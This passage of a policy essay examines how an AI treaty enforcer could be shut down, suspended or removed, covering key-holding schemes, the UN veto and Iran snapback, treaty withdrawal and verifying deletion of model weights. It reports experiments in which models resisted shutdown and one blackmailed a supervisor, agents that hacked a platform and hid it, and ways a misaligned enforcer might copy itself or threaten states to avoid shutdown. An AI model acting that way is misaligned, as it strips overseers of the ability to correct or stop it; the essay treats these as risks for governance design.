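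Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When researchers told the models to comply with shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs after they clarified that it should shut down even if this interrupted its task, but in only 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. According to Thorstad, a Google DeepMind team eliminated the remaining resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down, or by explaining that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them.

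Thorstad concludes that these results are weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The test involved one harmless task, and most of the problems that persisted came from one model. He is also cautious about drawing conclusions from an experiment in which Claude 4, after reading fictional emails, blackmailed a supervisor who planned to shut it down.

His caution is reasonable, and all these models are now old. But the original test resembles an enforcer's position in one important way, because shutdown would interrupt the models' task. An enforcer's task is to penalise violators, some of whom will try to stop it. Its instructions would have to state clearly that a valid shutdown order comes first, and its testers would have to use cases in which obeying the order lets a violator escape. A 2% failure rate would also be too high, because if the parties ordered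 20 stops, the enforcer would have about a one in three chance of resisting at least one.

BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft, published on 14 September, would require the company's AI never to resist correction or shutdown. The AI would also have to count any violation of the code as a failure, which is meant to stop it from going to dangerous lengths to complete a task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said the subject was urgent because about 700 OpenAI agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July and had at times tried to hide what they had done.

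Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, adds that users and businesses deploying the models could not override the code's red lines, and that any other AI system a model delegated work to would also have to obey shutdown instructions. Microsoft plans to revise the draft after a public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027, so the draft shows what the company wants but not yet how its models behave.

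The draft gives "authorised people" the right to shut a model down. A company can decide who they are through its chain of command. Two rival governments have no shared chain of command, so they would have to negotiate the list.

### Who should hold the keys?

The parties could divide the power to stop the enforcer in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who can abuse it | If the enforcer is at fault |
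|---|---|---|
| Each party can stop it alone | Any violator | It stops as soon as one party objects |
| A set number of parties must agree | A violator with enough friends | It stops if enough parties notice and want it stopped |
| Parties can suspend it but not redirect it | A violator that needs only a short gap | The harm stops, but repairs need separate approval |
| Shutdown takes effect after a delay | A violator that plans ahead | It keeps its powers until the delay ends |
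| Its authority expires unless renewed | Anyone who can block renewal | It keeps its powers until the expiry date |

If every party has its own key, v is 1 for everyone, which gives the best protection against a faulty enforcer and the worst against a cheat. Requiring several keys to stop the enforcer is a compromise. Suppose there are five parties, the accused always votes to stop the enforcer, and the other four decide independently. If the accused is guilty, each of the four has a 20% chance of voting with it. If the enforcer is at fault, each has an 80% chance of recognising the fault and voting to stop the enforcer.

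| Keys needed | Chance a guilty state blocks punishment (v) | Chance a faulty enforcer is stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 of 5 | 59% | 99.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 18% | 97% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 82% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 41% |

With two keys, v is only just below the limit of 0.6 from the first example. Three keys looks like the best choice here, but the figures depend on the parties deciding independently. If two of the other four always side with the accused, the accused can block every penalty under a three-key rule. The parties should therefore count blocs as well as states when they hand out keys. No number works well for a treaty between only the United States and China, because a one-key rule lets the violator stop the enforcer, and a two-key rule lets whichever state benefits from a fault keep the enforcer running.

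**Letting people suspend the enforcer but not redirect it** limits the damage that a stolen or misused key can do. Someone with the key could pause enforcement but couldn't order the enforcer to act against a rival. Even a short pause, though, could be valuable to a state on the verge of a decisive advantage.

**A delay** before shutdown stops an accused state from escaping a penalty that is about to take effect. If shutdown requires 60 days' notice, a penalty due in 30 days still takes effect. But a state could give notice first and start cheating on the day the enforcer stops, though other states would have 60 days to prepare. Leaving a faulty enforcer running that long may be tolerable if it only writes reports, but not if it commands weapons.

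**Expiry** is the only arrangement that lets people end a bad enforcer's authority by doing nothing. But a violator's allies can also easily protect it by refusing to renew that authority, as has happened in the UN Security Council.

### The veto

Each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can block enforcement with its veto, even against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcement. In February 2022, 11 of the 15 members supported a resolution deploring Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. The value of v is therefore 1 for a permanent member.

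A permanent member's veto can also protect its allies. In October 2017, investigators from the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. They needed the Security Council's approval to continue their work, but Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed it, and their mandate ended that November.

The veto also explains why the great powers joined the United Nations. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have accepted a council that could order a war against it, and such an order might have started a world war without enforcing anything. Powerful states would demand a similar veto from the builders of an AI enforcer.

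### A veto in reverse

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran found a clever way around the problem. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed that. So the Security Council resolution endorsing the deal, Resolution 2231, made the return of sanctions the default. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, describes the mechanism, known as "snapback", as a reverse veto:

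1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council that another has seriously failed to keep its commitments.
2. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the relief from sanctions.
3. If it doesn't, the old sanctions return automatically.

Any permanent member that wants the sanctions back can veto the resolution in the second step, but a member that opposes the sanctions cannot use its veto to block them.

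Snapback lets a single participant in the Iran nuclear deal start the countdown to renewed UN sanctions, which creates an opportunity for false accusations. The United States tried to trigger it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected that the United States was no longer a participant, and the attempt failed.

Britain, France and Germany triggered it again on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to continue the relief (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On Iran Sanctions*, 2025). A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so both would have failed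 even if no country had a veto. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions as having returned on 27 September.

Russia, China and Iran say the sanctions never returned. They argue that the Europeans skipped the deal's dispute procedure, which could take about 50 days. The Europeans had begun that procedure in 2020, but the commission that was supposed to hear the complaint never met. Sedehi points out that the Europeans had made the same argument when Iran cut back its commitments in response to the American withdrawal. The three governments also accuse the Europeans of acting in bad faith and breaking their own promises on trade. They say Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ending the sanctions for good.

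Snapback could not settle who was right, and Russia and China can still obstruct enforcement in other ways. The committee that oversees the sanctions works by consensus, so either country can stop it from adding a company to the sanctions list or even from setting an agenda. They can also block the return of the panel of experts that used to investigate violations. In June 2026 the Council had to vote, 11 to 2 with two abstentions, just to hold a meeting on the subject. Liberia proposed having the Secretariat do the reporting in the meantime, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

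Sanctions harm the violator less when many countries ignore them. In the example at the start of this section, with p at 0.5 and no blocking, deterrence fails if the penalty drops from 50 to below 20.

Expiring chip licences would avoid the trouble with committees, but not disputes over whether someone had validly triggered the penalty. A treaty should specify who decides that question, how quickly, and whether the penalty applies in the meantime.

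### What should keep running during a suspension?

Switching off an enforcer may cause harm. If chips need it to renew their licences, suspending it would gradually stop licensed chips everywhere, including those of states that have done nothing wrong. Soares and colleagues noted that defining safe shutdown is itself a difficult problem, as this case shows. A simple separate program could keep renewing existing licences during a suspension, without approving new chips.

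Monitoring should also continue. In 30 days without any monitoring, 1,000 hidden H100 chips could exceed MIRI's proposed training limit. But if people suspect the enforcer, they shouldn't leave it in charge of the cameras and network taps. The sensors could send their records to an archive that the enforcer can't change, and human inspectors could review the records with an older, simpler system.

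Suspending a penalty still lets a guilty state avoid it for a while, so suspension should be conditional. The treaty could grant it only if the accused state paused the disputed work under inspection, so that the state would gain little by stalling.

The parties could also borrow from snapback and make every suspension end after, say, 30 days unless a majority voted to extend it. A violator's allies could then not prolong a suspension just by refusing to agree. But a faulty enforcer would also come back by default. To prevent this, the parties could approve a backup system in advance, preferably from a different builder, and have it take over when the suspension ended.

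### When the shutdown itself breaks the treaty

Suppose the treaty requires three keys to stop the enforcer, and a state about to be punished steals the two it lacks. Or suppose the country hosting the enforcer cuts the power. If theft or a power cut can stop the enforcer, it may not deter a determined state.

An AI system can ignore an order with too few valid keys without resisting human control, just as a bank can refuse an unsigned cheque without defying its customer. Part of the answer is to have simple hardware outside the AI system count the keys and cut the power when there are enough, so that the AI doesn't decide whether it is shut down.

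An enforcer might actively resist shutdown by copying itself to other computers, locking out engineers or threatening the state trying to stop it. To resist only unlawful shutdowns, it would have to judge the law correctly, and the law can be disputed. Nine months after snapback was used, governments were still arguing over whether it was valid. A misaligned enforcer could resist every shutdown by declaring it unlawful.

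The stakes are also unequal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving in to an unlawful shutdown does 100 units of harm, and resisting a lawful attempt to stop a misaligned enforcer does 10,000. Resistance is then worthwhile only if the chance that the shutdown is unlawful exceeds 99%. The enforcer's own estimate of that chance would be least reliable when it mattered most, because its faulty judgement might be the reason people were trying to stop it.

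It would be safer to have the enforcer stop and leave any response to the other parties. A thief with enough keys would then gain a temporary suspension, and the sensors would keep recording throughout. If a host cut the power, the other governments would be alerted to the lost signal within minutes, and the treaty could allow an immediate inspection if the loss was unexplained. They would then have to work out whether the host had suffered a power failure, broken the treaty or decided to leave it.

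## How could a state leave, and when would the enforcer's mandate end?

Most treaties offer a lawful way to leave, and general international law adds a few more, so a departing government doesn't have to cut the enforcer's power. An AI enforcer would make these exits harder to use because it might be inside the departing state's own computers and weapons.

### The legal ways out

Under the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a state may leave a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty doesn't mention leaving, Article 56 presumes that no state may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Even then, the state must give 12 months' notice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) recounts that Humphrey Waldock, who helped draft the convention, wanted to list the treaties that run indefinitely,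 including disarmament treaties. The drafters were divided over his list, and the final text leaves room to argue about "nature" and intent. An AI treaty should therefore state its exit terms, since silence would not reliably prevent states from leaving.

A state can also argue that events have released it from a treaty. Article 60 covers material breach, which means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits such a breach, the other may end or suspend the treaty. If the treaty has more parties, the others can end it only if they all agree. But one state may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret weapon could under a disarmament treaty. An enforcer's finding of breach could therefore give the accuser grounds to stop complying. If the finding is wrong, an innocent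 state might be punished and the treaty might also end.

Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party withdraw because circumstances have changed, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms what they still have to do. Courts rarely accept this argument. In 1997 the International Court of Justice refused to let Hungary use it to end a 1977 agreement with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, although communism had since collapsed in both countries. A party to an AI treaty would struggle to argue that it hadn't foreseen rapid progress in AI.

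A state remains bound during its notice period, and Helfer points out that leaving does not end its responsibility for breaches it committed earlier.

### How often states use the exit

Exit clauses are common, though less so in security agreements. *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found that in a random sample of agreements registered with the United Nations, 70% let a state withdraw and 19% had an escape clause, which excuses a state from some obligations while it remains a member. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* adds that the typical agreement has a limited duration. In a smaller sample that Helfer cites, 60% of all agreements had an exit clause, but fewer than half of the security agreements did.

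States use withdrawal clauses more than lawyers once assumed. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 onwards, a state left a treaty every ten days on average. The withdrawals were concentrated in a few agreements, and only 191 of the 5,416 treaties concluded after 1945 (3.5%) had ever lost a member through withdrawal.

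These figures are weak evidence of how long a superpower would accept limits on its weapons. The count excludes treaties between two states, such as the ABM Treaty, and gives routine withdrawals from obsolete agreements the same weight as withdrawal from an arms treaty.

### Why a way out can bring states in

Helfer compares an exit clause to insurance. Suppose a government thinks a treaty has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to it and a 10% chance of being worth −120. If it could never leave, joining would be worth 9 − 12 = −3 on average, and it would refuse. If it could leave a bad treaty after losing only 20, joining would be worth 9 − 2 = 7. With an AI enforcer, governments would have no experience to help them judge the chance of a bad outcome, so an exit clause would matter more than usual.

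The option to leave harms the other parties. A state that expects its partner to quit has less reason to invest in compliance, and under an arms treaty it might keep a spare weapons programme. States can also use threats to leave as a bargaining tool. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both. A powerful state could use the same tactic to get an AI enforcer retrained in its favour.

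### What happened when nuclear states left

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a state leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it revived the notice and said it needed to wait only one more day. It had just expelled the inspectors, who had been guarding about 8,000 spent fuel rods that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

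The three-month notice period would have been too short even if North Korea had observed it, because the country had made the plutonium while it was still a member.

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty went more smoothly. George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and rogue states, and work on interceptor silos in Alaska began within days of the treaty's end in June 2002. Russia called the decision a mistake and abandoned START II, a warhead-reduction agreement that had never taken effect. But Russia had thousands of warheads and the planned American defence was small, so it had little it needed to rebuild quickly.

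In February 2019, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty and suspended its own obligations. It had accused Russia since 2014 of building a banned missile, which Russia denied. The treaty ended on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The treaty allowed research on such missiles, and the United States had announced its own in 2017, so its preparations began well before the notice period.

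New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had already used. In their podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After those six months, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *How the American "better" became the enemy of the good* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way.

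In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that US-Russia arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). China was still resisting a three-way treaty in mid-November (Outlook India, 2026, *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?*). A few days later, Blinova (2026) reported in Russian state media that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*). Negotiators sometimes favour end dates because they force the parties to renegotiate, but this end date did not.

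### Leaving when the enforcer is inside

A state leaving an AI enforcer might have to remove it from data centres, air defences and power grids, whereas the expiry of New START required no changes to missiles. If the state's chips could run only the enforcer's software, as in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, it would have to replace them. Supplying the original chips took nearly a year there. If the chips depended on 30-day licences, they would all stop working within a month of the state's departure unless the treaty provided otherwise.

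A state that wanted to leave safely would first order ordinary chips, write replacement software and train officers to run its air defences without the enforcer. An enforcer trained to spot a breakout could easily mistake these preparations for one. The state might therefore be penalised for cheating if it prepared before giving notice, but waiting might leave it undefended on the day it left.

The treaty could reduce this problem by listing what a departing state may do once it has given notice. For example, the state might be allowed to buy replacement chips but have to keep them under seal until the notice period ended. Every member could also maintain and rehearse a manual fallback for essential services from the start. The enforcer should have no say in whether a notice is valid, for the same reason that it shouldn't rule on its own shutdown. Arms control treaties usually let the departing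 state decide whether events are extraordinary enough to justify withdrawal.

The enforcer would have read years of a departing state's secret records, and the state would want them erased. The remaining members would worry that the state had copied the enforcer and could practise evading it.

### How long should the notice be?

Suppose a state gives N months' notice and obeys the treaty until they are over. It needs B months of work to gain a decisive advantage, but it has already done S months of that work in secret. It will be ready N + B − S months after giving notice. If the others need R months to restore the defences they gave up, its exit is tolerable to them only if

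N + B − S ≥ R, or N ≥ R − (B − S).

If they can't rule out that the work is already finished, they have to assume that S equals B. The rule is then N ≥ R, so the notice must last at least as long as the rebuilding.

For example, suppose R is 18 months, B is 12 and S is 4. The notice must then last at least 18 − (12 − 4) = 10 months. With three months' notice, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the departing state would be ready after 11 months, seven months before the others. With 12 months' notice, it would be ready after 20 months, two months after the others.

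That margin depends on inspectors stopping the secret work during the notice period. If the state continues at a quarter of its full speed, it does another three months' work during the 12 months of notice and is ready after 17 months, a month before the others. A notice period of about 13.3 months would make up for this. At half speed, however, the state could finish the remaining eight months of work in 16 months without leaving the treaty, and no notice period would be long enough. The real values would be very uncertain, especially S, which the departing state has a strong incentive to hide.

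The rule also works only if the other parties can start rebuilding on the day they receive the notice. By default, as Helfer explains, every party's obligations continue until the withdrawal takes effect. If the treaty bans the defences the others need, they can't start rebuilding before the departing state does, and a longer notice period doesn't help them. In a treaty with many members, the remaining parties would still be bound to each other after that state had left.

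An AI treaty should therefore let the remaining parties begin specified defensive preparations as soon as a state gives notice, while holding the departing state to its limits. A superpower might abuse this by persuading a small ally to give notice and then using the exemption to rearm against another state, so the permitted preparations should be in proportion to the departing state's strength.

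### Four ways to end a mandate

The parties also have to decide how long the enforcer keeps its powers if nobody leaves.

| Design | What ends the mandate | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Indefinite duration | A decision to end it | A poor enforcer stays because the parties can't agree to remove it |
| Fixed term | The calendar | Nothing replaces it |
| Renewal by vote | Too few votes to renew | States demand favours for their votes |
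| Staged return of powers | A schedule, with checks at each step | A strong state breaks away partway through |

**Indefinite duration** suits a ban that is meant to be permanent, such as the one on chemical weapons. It is risky for an untested AI enforcer, because it could keep a bad one in place for a very long time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a more cautious model. Its members initially gave it 25 years and extended it indefinitely in 1995, after they had seen it work.

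A fixed term weakens deterrence as the end approaches. Suppose a breach is worth 10, the chance of punishment is 0.5, and the penalty is a loss of 5 for each month it lasts. If penalties stop when the mandate does, the expected penalty is 2.5 for each month remaining, so a state gains by cheating in the last four months. Letting penalties outlast the enforcer solves this. The Energy Charter Treaty is a precedent, since it continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state withdraws (Huikuri 2023).

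**Renewal by vote** makes the parties review the enforcer's record, but if renewal must be unanimous, any state can end the mandate, including one the enforcer is about to find in violation. If a majority is enough, an outvoted state has to accept an enforcer it no longer trusts or leave the treaty.

In a **staged return**, the enforcer would give back control of weapons first, then the power to impose penalties, and monitoring last, because states need warning most when little else restrains their rivals. This would reverse the gradual replacement in *AI 2027*. The stronger state would regain its advantage while the enforcer was still in some of its systems, so the weaker state should get its systems back first.

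The treaty's limits and the enforcer's mandate don't have to end together. The parties could make the limits indefinite but appoint the enforcer for, say, five years, and human inspectors would take over if a vote to renew its mandate failed. This seems the best of these arrangements, as long as the inspectors keep up their skills.

### Does MIRI's agreement have an exit plan?

MIRI's proposed ban on superintelligence relies on human officials, but its withdrawal terms would suit an AI enforcer too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets no end date for the ban and lets a state leave on 12 months' notice. During those months, the state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI. It must hand over its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, or make them permanently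 inoperable. The remaining parties may still sabotage or attack any later attempt to build superintelligence.

These terms make B in the notice formula very long, since a state without chips or chip factories would take years to break out. They also remove most of the insurance value of leaving, because a state that left would escape the treaty's votes and routine inspections but would have fewer chips than members were allowed. MIRI argues that a single superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so nobody can have a right to leave and build one.

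The terms would be hard to apply to a superpower. A government that believed its supreme interests were at stake would be unlikely to surrender its chips. The Executive Council, which would help oversee the chips' removal, would begin with only the United States and China as members, so if either left, the Council would consist of the departing state and its main rival. The earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, admits that sanctions didn't stop North Korea and suggests stronger options, such as giving each country kill switches for the other's data centres, or moving important AI infrastructure to third countries where the other parties could seize it.

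People also disagree about how the whole world would leave the ban. MIRI wants the halt to last until AI development can proceed safely, which might take decades. Some supporters of Plan A object that this is not an exit plan. They argue that banning much AI research would slow the safety work that could justify lifting the ban, and that the regime might collapse before that work is done, as such regimes often have in their wargames. Defenders of MIRI's approach reply that the agreement's governing body could relax the limits once developers made a credible case that a system was safe, and that the people in charge by then would know better what to require.

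MIRI's agreement provides for a review every three years, and the Council can amend it by consensus. But it has no test for when the halt should end, and the consensus rule means that the United States or China could keep the ban in place if it thought resuming would favour the other. The parties could at least agree in advance on who would judge a safety case and what evidence that judge would need to see.

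### Who would confirm that it is off?

In 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart. IAEA inspectors compared the country's production records with the uranium it still had and found no sign that any was missing. That method works because uranium can't be copied. An enforcer's weights are a computer file, so deleting every known copy doesn't show that no others exist.

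The enforcer can't certify its own removal, because a misaligned system might leave some copies out of its report, and that report could look the same as an honest system's list of every copy it knew of. The enforcer's builder might also want to keep a copy. Joint teams from rival parties, including whichever government trusts the enforcer least, should therefore verify the removal, using instruments that the enforcer has never controlled.

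If the enforcer had run in a few buildings, the teams could disconnect the power, remove the chips and watch each other destroy the storage. If it had run on most of the world's chips, they would have to rely on random samples, as inspectors do when checking a data centre's work. Even if the samples showed that it remained on fewer than 1% of 10 million chips, it could still be on nearly 100,000, which is plenty to keep it running.

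The builders could encrypt the enforcer's weights so that only its own hardware could unlock them, using keys from every party, if they planned for this from the beginning. When the mandate ended, each party would destroy its key in front of the others. If even one party did so honestly, any stolen copy of the encrypted file would be useless, unless someone had secretly duplicated that party's key or captured the weights while they were unlocked. But any party could also stop the enforcer early by withholding its key the next time the hardware restarted.

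The parties could never be certain that every copy of the enforcer had been deleted. They should keep counting chips and metering power for some years after shutting it down, to make it hard for any remaining copy to get enough chips to run.

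## Would such an enforcer be a world government?

An enforcer that states can't easily leave or remove begins to resemble a government over them, but whether it would be one depends on the definition. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force within a territory. Craig, in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, applies this to the whole planet, using four criteria from the political theorist Alexander Wendt. A world state would hold a monopoly on force, its subjects would accept that force as legitimate, it could make and enforce law over all of them, and it could act as a single body. Craig treats the monopoly on weapons of war as indispensable, because a world government without it could not make a nuclear power obey.

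A singleton, meaning a single decision-making agency at the highest level, is a broader idea than a world government. According to *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), it can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and can control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost invisible in daily life and acted only to guarantee security.

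That machine is close to what some advocates of an AI enforcer want. Bostrom's definition of a singleton depends on what an agency can do, even if it does very little. An AI system that could defeat every army, but used that power only to stop missile tests, would probably be a singleton even if it collected no taxes. Bodies with one limited task and no means of compelling anyone are at the other extreme. One example is the Universal Postal Union, which sets rules for international mail. Nearly every state belongs to it, and none fears that it will seek more power.

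### The Baruch Plan

Governments have argued about a powerful single-purpose authority before. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) recounts that after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Albert Einstein and other prominent Americans called for the immediate creation of a world state to prevent atomic war. The American government proposed a narrower plan, which Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen delegate, presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946.

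Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage all atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with uranium ore, and license all other atomic activity. Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, and Baruch wanted it to lead the world in atomic knowledge so that it could recognise misuse. Inspection would also be simpler. As the Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains, a country would be in breach merely by possessing a uranium enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have to work out what the plant was for.

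The plan built on an earlier report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, but Baruch added automatic punishment that no Security Council veto could block. He argued that "the bomb does not wait upon debate," and estimated that a country could build a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed an immediate convention against atomic weapons, with detailed controls to follow. In a speech recorded in the UN Security Council's *Hundred and sixth meeting* (1947), he accused the United States of postponing a ban indefinitely while trying to keep its monopoly. He agreed that violators deserved punishment, and would let an inspection agency make some decisions by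 majority vote. But he refused to give up the veto over sanctions, arguing that abolishing it would treat the great powers as likely violators from the outset.

Soviet leaders were the most likely violators, but they had good reason to expect to lose any vote. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, ten of the commission's 12 members backed a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then stalled in the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

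Neither government may have been willing to accept a workable plan. In August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and the Wilson Center quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would not have given it up. Washington also felt exposed. OSTI's *International control*, part of an American government history, notes that the United States was rapidly demobilising while Soviet troops remained a threat in Europe. Craig quotes the American Joint Chiefs of Staff as saying that even a "99% guarantee" against cheating was not good enough. He thinks there was no chance that Stalin would accept Baruch's terms, which allowed Washington to blame Moscow for the failure.

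The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and the far weaker IAEA was founded in 1957. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which draws lessons from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for international control can win broad support. The ten votes support this finding, but broad support could not replace Soviet consent. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes more cautiously that, for AI, a single powerful monopoly may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. A neutral AI judge might have eased Soviet fears of a Western majority, but it would not have settled who had to disarm first.

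### Six tests

Baruch's Authority would have dealt with only one subject, yet it would have put foreign managers in Soviet mines. So a narrow subject does not show how much a body governs. Six questions give a fuller picture:

- **Breadth:** How many subjects does it cover?
- **Discretion:** How freely can it interpret its rules?
- **Force:** What can it do to a state that refuses to obey?
- **Jurisdiction:** Who decides whether a case falls within its powers?
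- **Amendment:** Who can change its mandate?
- **Exit:** Can a state leave?

The table applies them to typical versions of four designs and to Consensus-1, the fictional enforcer that runs on most of the world's AI chips.

| | Monitor | Court | Chip controller | Armed enforcer | Consensus-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One treaty | One treaty | One treaty, but chips serve the whole economy | One treaty | Arms, AI development and a secret division of space |
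| Discretion | Little | Wide | Some | Some, under time pressure | Very wide |
| Force | None | None | Switches off chips | Its own weapons | Control of most AI chips |
| Jurisdiction | The parties decide | Usually the court | The parties or a court | The enforcer, if nobody can overrule it | Consensus-1, in practice |
| Amendment | The parties | The parties, though rulings can stretch it | Whoever controls the software | The parties, if it obeys them | Its makers tried to prevent any change |
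| Exit | Easy | Easy, after notice | Legal, but requires new chips | Only if it lets them go | Requires replacing most chips |

No single feature makes a body a government. The International Court of Justice settles disputes about its own jurisdiction, but it hears only states that have consented and has no police. States can also tolerate a powerful enforcer if they can leave it, or one they can't leave if it only writes reports. The danger comes when an enforcer can use force and decide its own jurisdiction, and states can't leave, because then only its own restraint keeps it within its mandate.

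By these tests, the monitor and the court are not governments. The chip controller is harder to classify. Its treaty may cover only AI, but if banks, hospitals and armies depend on the chips, the controller has power over them too. An armed enforcer that held the only major weapons would meet Craig's basic condition for a world state, even if its treaty limited its role. Consensus-1 would almost certainly be a singleton.

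### How a narrow mandate grows

A treaty might require an enforcer only to stop secret work on dangerous AI, but the enforcer would have to monitor a great many chips to do this. The records from that monitoring could also expose tax fraud, a competitor's research or a dissident's plans. After a terrorist attack, a government might ask the enforcer to search them just once. If the other parties agreed, they would find it harder to refuse later requests.

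*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this problem with Plan A, which would give governments physical access to most AI activity in readable form. The plan would allow some consumer computing to keep no record of users' requests, capped worldwide at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. Another 100 million could offer a weaker, probabilistic guarantee of privacy, and 100 billion would offer none. If the world reached all three caps, about one chip in a million would carry the full guarantee.

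The critic also thinks the privacy rules would be easy to drop, since the plan's elaborate safeguards against leaving the treaty don't protect them. A co-author of Plan A replied that surveillance would be even worse under most of the alternatives, where fewer companies and countries would have advanced AI and the public would know less about how it worked. He added that the plan could still work with a much larger share of private computing, which suggests that much of the surveillance is optional.

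Technical progress can widen an enforcer's mandate even if the treaty's text stays the same. Suppose a treaty covers every cluster able to train a model of a certain ability, which takes 10,000 chips today. If the computing required falls by a factor of three each year, the threshold drops to about 41 chips after five years and fewer than two after eight. An enforcer that began by monitoring large data centres would then have to monitor desktop computers. Baruch expected something similar with atomic energy, and wanted the Authority to keep revising the line between dangerous and harmless work. He also hoped that success in controlling the bomb would lead to control of other weapons, and perhaps of war itself.

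Bostrom points out that a machine need not share human bureaucracies' tendency to expand their powers. It has no officials looking for promotion. But an enforcer trained to minimise violations would have a reason to seek more information, and the governments using it would still have their own reasons to do the same.

The IAEA is fairly good evidence that a mandate can stay narrow. After nearly 70 years, it still deals only with nuclear matters. Its inspection powers did grow after it missed Iraq's secret programme. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. But each state chooses whether to accept the protocol, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. The need for consent has limited the agency's mandate but has also made the agency easier to defy.

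The Security Council has expanded its role much further without any amendment to its powers. The UN Charter allows it to act against any "threat to the peace" and to decide what counts as one. It rarely used this power during the Cold War, but in 1993 it created a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia. In 2001 it ordered every state to outlaw the financing of terrorism, and in 2014 it declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace. Each step had an obvious justification, but a body created to stop wars now sometimes makes law for the whole world. It still falls short of a world government because it has no army and any permanent member can block it.

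An AI enforcer that needed each state's consent to new powers would probably stay about as narrow as the IAEA. If it could interpret its mandate as freely as the Security Council does and had its own means of coercion, its powers could grow as the Council's have, without being limited by a veto or by dependence on states' armies. Surveillance can also be used for other purposes without any change of mandate, as UNSCOM's reportedly was in Iraq.

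### Could some dangers require global enforcement?

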